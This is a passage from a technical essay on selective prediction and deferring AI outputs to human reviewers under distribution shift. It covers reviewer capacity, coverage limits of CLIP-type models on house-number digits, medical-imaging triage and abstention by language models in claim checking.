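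A simpler method is to cap the deferral rate. Bondi and colleagues chose thresholds that gave the highest accuracy while deferring no more than a fixed share of photographs. The queue model in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* raises the permitted error rate during use until deferrals fit the reviewers' capacity. In the example, capping deferrals at 11% when the accuracy target calls for 14% means accepting 30 more answers an hour. If the classifier gets 60% of those right, that adds 12 mistakes an hour. If a shift caused the excess deferrals, the error rate may exceed even the raised limit, because the calibration data no longer match the new data.

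*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI-written submissions, instead caps the reviewers' total working time, for example at 100 hours a week. Reviewers take submissions in order of arrival and stop when the hours run out. This prevents overload however many submissions arrive, but the backlog can grow without limit, so submitters can still face delays.

Reviewers can also have individual limits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that assigns cases to several experts, each with a maximum workload, using estimates of how often each expert is wrong. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a reviewer's accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled, and the system chooses which inputs to defer while keeping the total between a lower and an upper bound. Suppose a reviewer is right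 98% of the time for the first 500 images of the day and 90% after that. If the classifier defers 1,000 images that day, the reviewer's average accuracy falls to 94%, and deferring more would lower it further.

### Reviewing less carefully

When the queue is too long, reviewers may keep up by checking less. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives this from a model in which time spent checking one AI output delays all the work behind it. As congestion grows, reviewers should become more selective about which outputs they check, but they should check more when mistakes are more serious.

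*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Programmers there submit each code change as a "pull request", which colleagues can review before it goes in. From early 2025 to April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

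The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were approved without comment throughout. Because there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People did more careful reviewing than before, but not nearly enough to keep up with the volume. Automated reviewers covered much of the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

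He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. That measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet, and an approval without comment can still follow a careful reading. The company also didn't use a confidence score to choose which code people read, as a selective classifier would. Still, its experience suggests that doubling the number of deferrals may not double the attention people give them.

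On SVHN, careless review would quickly cancel the advantage of abstaining. Suppose reviewers see the unadapted classifier's answers and confirm one in ten without looking at the image. Only a quarter of those answers are right, so whole-system accuracy falls from 98.0% to 90.7%. The system with 1,000 labels achieves about the same accuracy, but people handle only 1,325 images instead of 26,011. Hiding the classifier's answer prevents this particular shortcut, and it also improved accuracy in the wildlife study.

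### Abstain, label first or don't deploy

The decision depends on how accurate the classifier is on the shifted data, how many deferrals the reviewers can handle, and how much adaptation helps. A random sample of 300 labelled inputs is enough to estimate the accuracy roughly. On SVHN, the classifier would get about 74 of 300 right, an accuracy of 25%, give or take five points. Dividing the upper end of that range by the 90% accuracy target gives a coverage limit of about 33%. If reviewers can handle only half of the images, the classifier would have to cover the other half. No confidence score can make that possible at the target accuracy, so the operator has to retrain the classifier or leave it out.

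The choice is less clear on CINIC-10. The classifier defers 42.6% of the photographs when it uses softmax response, and would defer 21.1% with a perfect confidence score. If reviewers can handle 45%, the operator can keep the classifier and abstain. If they can handle only 30%, a better score might be enough, but labelling probably isn't, because ASPEST with 2,000 labels still defers 33.2% of the remaining photographs. If a better score isn't enough either, the operator would have to hire more reviewers or accept a lower accuracy target.

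Abstaining with the existing classifier makes sense if deferrals stay well within review capacity, say below 85% of it in the queue example, and an audit confirms that the accepted answers meet the accuracy target. It is also the better choice for small batches, where retraining would cost more than it saves.

Labelling first makes sense if the batch is large enough to satisfy the cost formula and a trial shows that coverage at the accuracy target rises. People can run the trial by retraining the classifier on a few hundred labels and comparing it with the old one on the 300 random inputs, which they must keep out of the training. The trial would easily detect a jump in coverage from almost nothing to 50%, as on SVHN, but 300 inputs are too few to reliably tell a gain of a few points from a loss like the one on the Amazon reviews.

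An operator shouldn't deploy the classifier if neither route brings deferrals within capacity, if nobody can audit its answers, or if its mistakes cost more than the reviews it saves. The last condition rules out the unadapted digit classifier even if its mistakes cost nothing, because it saves 21 reviews and even the smallest audit requires 29.

Without the classifier, people have to review every input, and they may not have time for that either. In the queue example, they can review 120 of the 1,000 scans that arrive each hour. The operator then has to accept fewer scans, find more reviewers or leave some inputs without an answer. A house number can be missing from a map for a while, but a patient may not be able to wait for a diagnosis.

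## Whether the digit result holds for current models and deployed systems

The 0.08% coverage comes from a small network trained only on handwritten digits. Few operators today would choose such a network to read house numbers, since they could start from a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which probably include doors and street signs. On this view, the SVHN test mostly shows what happens when an operator uses the wrong classifier.

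The digit test is worth taking seriously because neither cause of the lost coverage is specific to small networks. Any classifier can give wrong answers on unfamiliar data and rank them above its right ones. The digit test makes both problems easy to measure, because people can read nearly all the images and unclear labels explain very little of the loss. How well the test represents current systems depends on how accurate pretrained models are on unfamiliar data, how well they rank their answers, and how strict the accuracy target is.

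### Pretrained models on house numbers

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on about 400 million images paired with text from the internet. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of the number 7", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a zero-shot accuracy of 51.0% on SVHN, compared with 96.4% for the best system trained on the dataset. CLIP had trouble with repeated digits and with blurry, low-resolution images. It also had to read whole house numbers, which is harder than reading the single digits in Chen and colleagues' test. For a two-digit number, 51% accuracy corresponds to about 71% per digit if errors on the two digits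 are independent.

*SuperCLIP* (2025) gives newer figures for twelve models that differ in size, training method and training mix. Half are ordinary CLIP models, and the other half add a simple classification task to CLIP's training. The next table shows the accuracy of five of them and the coverage limit each accuracy implies at a 90% accuracy target.

| Model | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on SVHN | Coverage limit on SVHN |
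|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier trained on MNIST | 99.40% | 24.68% | 27.4% |
| CLIP, 2021 (whole house numbers) | 88.4% | 51.0% | 56.7% |
| CLIP, base size | 44.1% | 39.2% | 43.6% |
| CLIP, large | 55.6% | 41.4% | 46.0% |
| SuperCLIP, large | 62.3% | 45.7% | 50.8% |
| Best of the twelve on SVHN | 74.2% | 47.6% | 52.9% |
| Worst of the twelve on SVHN | 60.1% | 15.0% | 16.7% |

In the best case, pretraining roughly doubles the coverage limit, but people would still have to review at least 43% of the house numbers. The worst pretrained model has a lower limit than the digit classifier, even though it is more accurate on MNIST than the ordinary large CLIP model. Accuracy on one digit dataset is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the other, even for models trained on neither.

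These are research models, small by 2026 standards, so their results don't show how well the strongest current systems read house numbers. The results also give only an upper limit on coverage, and with softmax response the actual coverage could be anywhere from zero to that limit.

The wording of the classes matters too. In *MYOPIA* (2026), a small version of CLIP got 21.6% of MNIST right with plain class names and 32.7% with a one-sentence description of each digit. A method that also used broader groups of classes got 10.8%. Across these three methods, the same network's coverage limit at 90% accuracy ranged from 12% to 36%. Larger models do much better. *MIEB* (2025), a benchmark of image models, lists zero-shot accuracies on MNIST of 62.9% for a large CLIP model and 88.8% for the commercial model voyage-multimodal-3. CLIP's accuracy on a task depends on the version and the wording, so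 an operator can't expect to match a published figure.

### Whether the models had already seen SVHN

SVHN has been available for download since 2011, so a large web crawl may have collected some of its images. If it did, accuracy on SVHN could overstate how well a model reads new house numbers, and the coverage limits above would be too high.

Copied test images probably have little effect on CLIP's accuracy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes a search of the training data for near-duplicates of images in 35 test collections. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest estimated gain in overall accuracy was 0.6 points. In one collection of photographs from 211 countries and territories, 21.5% of the test images overlapped with the training data, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the accompanying texts often didn't mention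 the location. A copied image of a house number would likewise help CLIP little if its caption didn't give the number. However, nobody could check how many duplicates the search missed among the 400 million training images.

Overlap with similar images matters more than overlap with exact copies. The same investigation found almost no training images that resembled MNIST digits. CLIP got 88.4% of MNIST right, compared with 92.5% for a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. The paper concludes that CLIP does little to fix poor generalisation and instead relies on its training set being so varied that nothing will be unfamiliar, which the paper calls a "naive assumption".

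Models with narrower training data do worse on SVHN. *Contrastive Alignment of Vision to Language Through Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) tested models trained to match images with text using COCO, a collection of photographs of common objects. The larger ones got less than 10% of SVHN right, so their coverage limit at 90% accuracy is below 11%. The paper suggests that models can't learn the names of digits from COCO. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller models did better with the same data.

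Familiarity with a type of image doesn't fully explain accuracy. All twelve models in the *SuperCLIP* comparison classify MNIST more accurately than SVHN, even though house numbers like SVHN's are probably more common on the web than scans of isolated handwritten digits like MNIST's. Blur, clutter and neighbouring digits may make SVHN harder even for a model trained on many photographs of houses.

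### How pretraining changes the effect of a shift

Pretraining helps more on shifts in which familiar objects appear in a new style. CLIP's developers compared it with a strong classifier trained for ImageNet, and also with a version of CLIP whose final layer they had fitted to ImageNet's labels. Their accuracies give these coverage limits at a 90% accuracy target:

| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
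|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, trained for ImageNet | 98.1% | 83.0% | 52.9% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 84.7% | 98.8% | 66.9% |
| CLIP, final layer fitted to ImageNet | 94.9% | 93.6% | 63.8% |

When the images change from photographs to sketches, the limit falls by 45 points for EfficientNet but only 18 for zero-shot CLIP. This suggests that the digit classifier's large loss comes partly from its narrow training. Fitting CLIP's final layer to ImageNet raises its limit on the photographs by 10 points but lowers it on both kinds of artwork. Labelled source data can therefore make a classifier look better before deployment but leave it with less coverage after a shift. Most of Chen and colleagues' gains came from labelling the shifted data instead.

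A higher limit doesn't guarantee that the confidence score will rank answers well. Heng and Soh found that softmax response can rank CLIP's answers badly even without a shift, so an operator who replaces the digit classifier with a pretrained model still has to choose a confidence score.

### A strict accuracy target brings the problem back

Suppose a current model reads 95% of house numbers correctly. At a 90% accuracy target it can answer all of them, and the digit result no longer applies. But many applications require more than 90%, and once the target exceeds 95%, ranking answers by confidence matters again. The minimum ratio in the next table is the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted, the same ratio used earlier to compare confidence scores.

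| Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy target | Coverage limit | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.68% (digit classifier on SVHN) | 90% | 27.4% | 27.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 100% | none |
| 95% | 98% | 96.9% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 99% | 96.0% | 5.2 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 52.6 |

At a 99.9% accuracy target, the accurate model needs a confidence score that separates right from wrong answers almost twice as sharply as the digit classifier needs at 90%. A few confident mistakes can also greatly reduce its coverage. The model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly, so the answers it keeps can include at most nine wrong ones. If ten wrong answers share the highest score, no threshold meets the target and coverage is zero, even though the model is right 95% of the time.

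The best reason to think the digit result matters in practice is that a better model still loses coverage under distribution shift, but at stricter accuracy targets. Such targets are common where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Medical images

Medical classifiers often move between hospitals, scanners and patient groups. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) tested BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for biomedical images, on two collections of skin-lesion photographs. On HAM10000, the source data, the model chose the correct diagnosis out of seven 56.5% of the time. Its coverage at 90% accuracy can therefore be at most 62.8% before any shift.

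A version that deferred 3.6% of these images raised accuracy on the rest to 57.2%. Deferring only mistakes would have raised it to 58.6%, so the rule achieved about a third of the possible gain. Even a perfect rule could raise accuracy only slightly at such a low deferral rate, and the result does not show how many lesions the model could diagnose at an accuracy doctors would accept.

The study also built conformal prediction sets, which list several possible diagnoses. On HAM10000, the sets contained the right diagnosis 96.0% of the time, but they listed five of the seven possibilities on average. On the second collection, ISIC 2019, they still contained the right diagnosis in 98.5% of melanoma cases, but in only 21.1% of cases of actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. A shift can thus severely hurt patients with one condition while barely affecting those with another. These tests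 used archived photographs, so they don't show what would happen in a clinic.

Triage in breast screening needs a safety measure other than selective accuracy. Suppose a system clears mammograms that look normal and sends the rest to radiologists. If 60 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer, clearing everyone would give 100% coverage and 99.4% selective accuracy while missing every cancer. A useful test limits the share of cancers the system may clear, say to 5%, and measures how many mammograms it can clear within that limit.

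The next table shows what a threshold chosen at one hospital might do at two others. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Hospital | Normal mammograms cleared | Cancers cleared | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 3 of 60 | 59.7% | 99.95% |
| Scanner that makes tissue look more suspicious | 20% | 1 of 60 | 19.9% | 99.95% |
| Scanner that makes tissue look less suspicious | 80% | 12 of 60 | 79.6% | 99.85% |

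Staff at the second hospital would notice the extra work straight away. At the third, the system appears to have improved because coverage rises by 20 points and selective accuracy barely changes, but the number of missed cancers has quadrupled.

Checking the limit at a new hospital takes far more labels than checking a digit classifier. To be 95% confident that the system clears no more than 5% of cancers, radiologists would need a random sample containing 59 cancers, none of which the system cleared. At 60 cancers per 10,000 women, that would require about 9,800 mammograms and enough follow-up to find cancers the radiologists themselves missed. A system that clears only 2% of cancers would pass this test 30% of the time, so a practical study would have to be larger.

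### Language models on unfamiliar tasks

Language models can also lose most of their coverage at a fixed accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' test, the two models could answer only about 5% and 21% of news questions at 90% accuracy. Both figures are far above 0.08%, but people would still have to answer most of the questions.

News is a familiar subject for models trained on so much text, and the news questions may be harder than the Wikipedia questions used for calibration, so the low coverage can't be attributed to the shift alone. It does show that broad pretraining doesn't guarantee high coverage. A threshold certified on other tasks can also fail, as one did on exam questions in the *SHIFT-JEV* tests.

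Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, let six language models abstain when checking scientific claims and answering biomedical questions. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true, and marks at least one as critical.
2. A second model compares each condition with every sentence of evidence. It estimates the probability that the sentence supports the condition and the probability that it contradicts it.
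3. For each condition, the system takes the highest support and the highest contradiction. If any critical condition is contradicted, it answers "refutes". If all are supported, it answers "supports". Otherwise it answers "not enough information".
4. The confidence score is the largest difference, in either direction, between support and contradiction among the critical conditions. The system abstains if the score is below the threshold.

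The second model was trained on general text and not on either scientific dataset, so its probabilities are also subject to distribution shift. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that accuracy differed only modestly between the six models, while abstaining substantially reduced the error rate at moderate coverage. This suggests that the scores remain useful on unfamiliar material. But an operator can't determine from a lower error rate at a given coverage how many claims the system can handle at a required accuracy.

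The confidence score could also be high when the answer is wrong. Suppose a claim has two critical conditions, that the patients were over 60 and that a drug lowered their blood pressure. The evidence supports the first with a difference of 0.95, but the second model misses the sentence about blood pressure and gives a difference of 0.02. The system answers "not enough information" because of the blood pressure condition, but takes its confidence of 0.95 from the age condition. Claims with more conditions also have more chances of a high score. For "supports", it would make more sense to use the weakest condition, since all of them must hold.

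Coverage is also harder to interpret here. A verdict of "not enough information" counts toward coverage unless its confidence score is too low. That verdict may be correct, but anyone who needs to know whether the claim is true still has to look for more evidence. A coverage figure for such a system should therefore show separately how many claims the system supported or refuted.

### Signs that a shift will cost much coverage

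Little overlap between the source and shifted data is a warning that doesn't require labels. Rabanser and Papernot bound the extra gap due to a shift by a distance between the two datasets:

extra gap ≤ largest value, over a chosen family of functions f, of |average f on source data − average f on shifted data|

For example, let f be 1 if an image has a blank margin and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is close to 1 on MNIST and close to 0 on SVHN, so if the family includes f, the bound is close to 100 points. A bound that large allows a total loss but doesn't predict one, because a classifier that had also learned from other images of house numbers could do well on SVHN even though the distance between the two datasets would be the same.

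The exact contents of a pretrained model's source data may be unknown. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses CLIP's internal features to estimate how unfamiliar a dataset is. It measures how far apart the classes lie, both in the images and in the texts that name them. CLIP has trouble distinguishing classes that lie close together, so this estimate is more relevant to accuracy than a comparison of raw pixels. However, averaging the image features of each class requires some labels or guesses at them.

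Low accuracy on the shifted data is a more direct sign because it sets the coverage limit. Ranking Chen and colleagues' eight shifts by coverage limit gives nearly the same order as ranking them by actual coverage with softmax response, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Part of that agreement is automatic, since coverage can't exceed its limit. The exceptions are SVHN, which has a higher limit than sketches but much lower coverage, and Amazon Review, which has a higher limit than the satellite images but lower coverage.

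Confident errors are the likely reason for exceptions like SVHN, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal them. A quick check is to label the 100 shifted inputs the classifier is most confident about. On SVHN, at least 11 of the digit classifier's top 100 answers must be wrong, because otherwise its coverage at 90% accuracy would be higher than 0.08%. Many errors in the top 100 would show that a strict target is out of reach or nearly so, though finding none wouldn't prove that the ranking is good further down.

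*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) found a related pattern in the conformal sets of 12 pretrained models, using ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult ones. The more a model's scores shifted between the two datasets, the less often its sets contained the correct label, with a correlation of −0.99. All 12 results come from the same pair of datasets, so they show which models lost the most coverage under one shift, not which shifts are worst. Conformal scores also usually depend on the correct label, and when they do, an operator with only unlabelled inputs couldn't calculate the score shift as a warning of lower coverage.

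### The measurement that accuracy tables leave out

Operators need to know coverage at the required accuracy, measured on a random labelled sample of the inputs the system will receive. The SVHN results for pretrained models are accuracies, which give only an upper limit on that coverage. Developers could report coverage on SVHN with little extra work. SVHN is one of 38 tasks in the DataComp suite, a standard set of zero-shot tests listed in *LongProLIP* (2025). Anyone who calculates accuracy on it already has the labels and the model's scores, and needs only to sort the answers by score and count the mistakes.

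Deployment reports should give the figure separately for each hospital, scanner or other source of inputs, because an average can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose a system receives 9,000 scans from one hospital, answers 6,300 and gets 6,111 right, for a selective accuracy of 97%. It receives 1,000 from another, answers 400 and gets 280 right, or 70%. Across both hospitals, the system has 67% coverage and 95.4% selective accuracy, so it meets a 90% accuracy target overall while falling well short of it at the second hospital.
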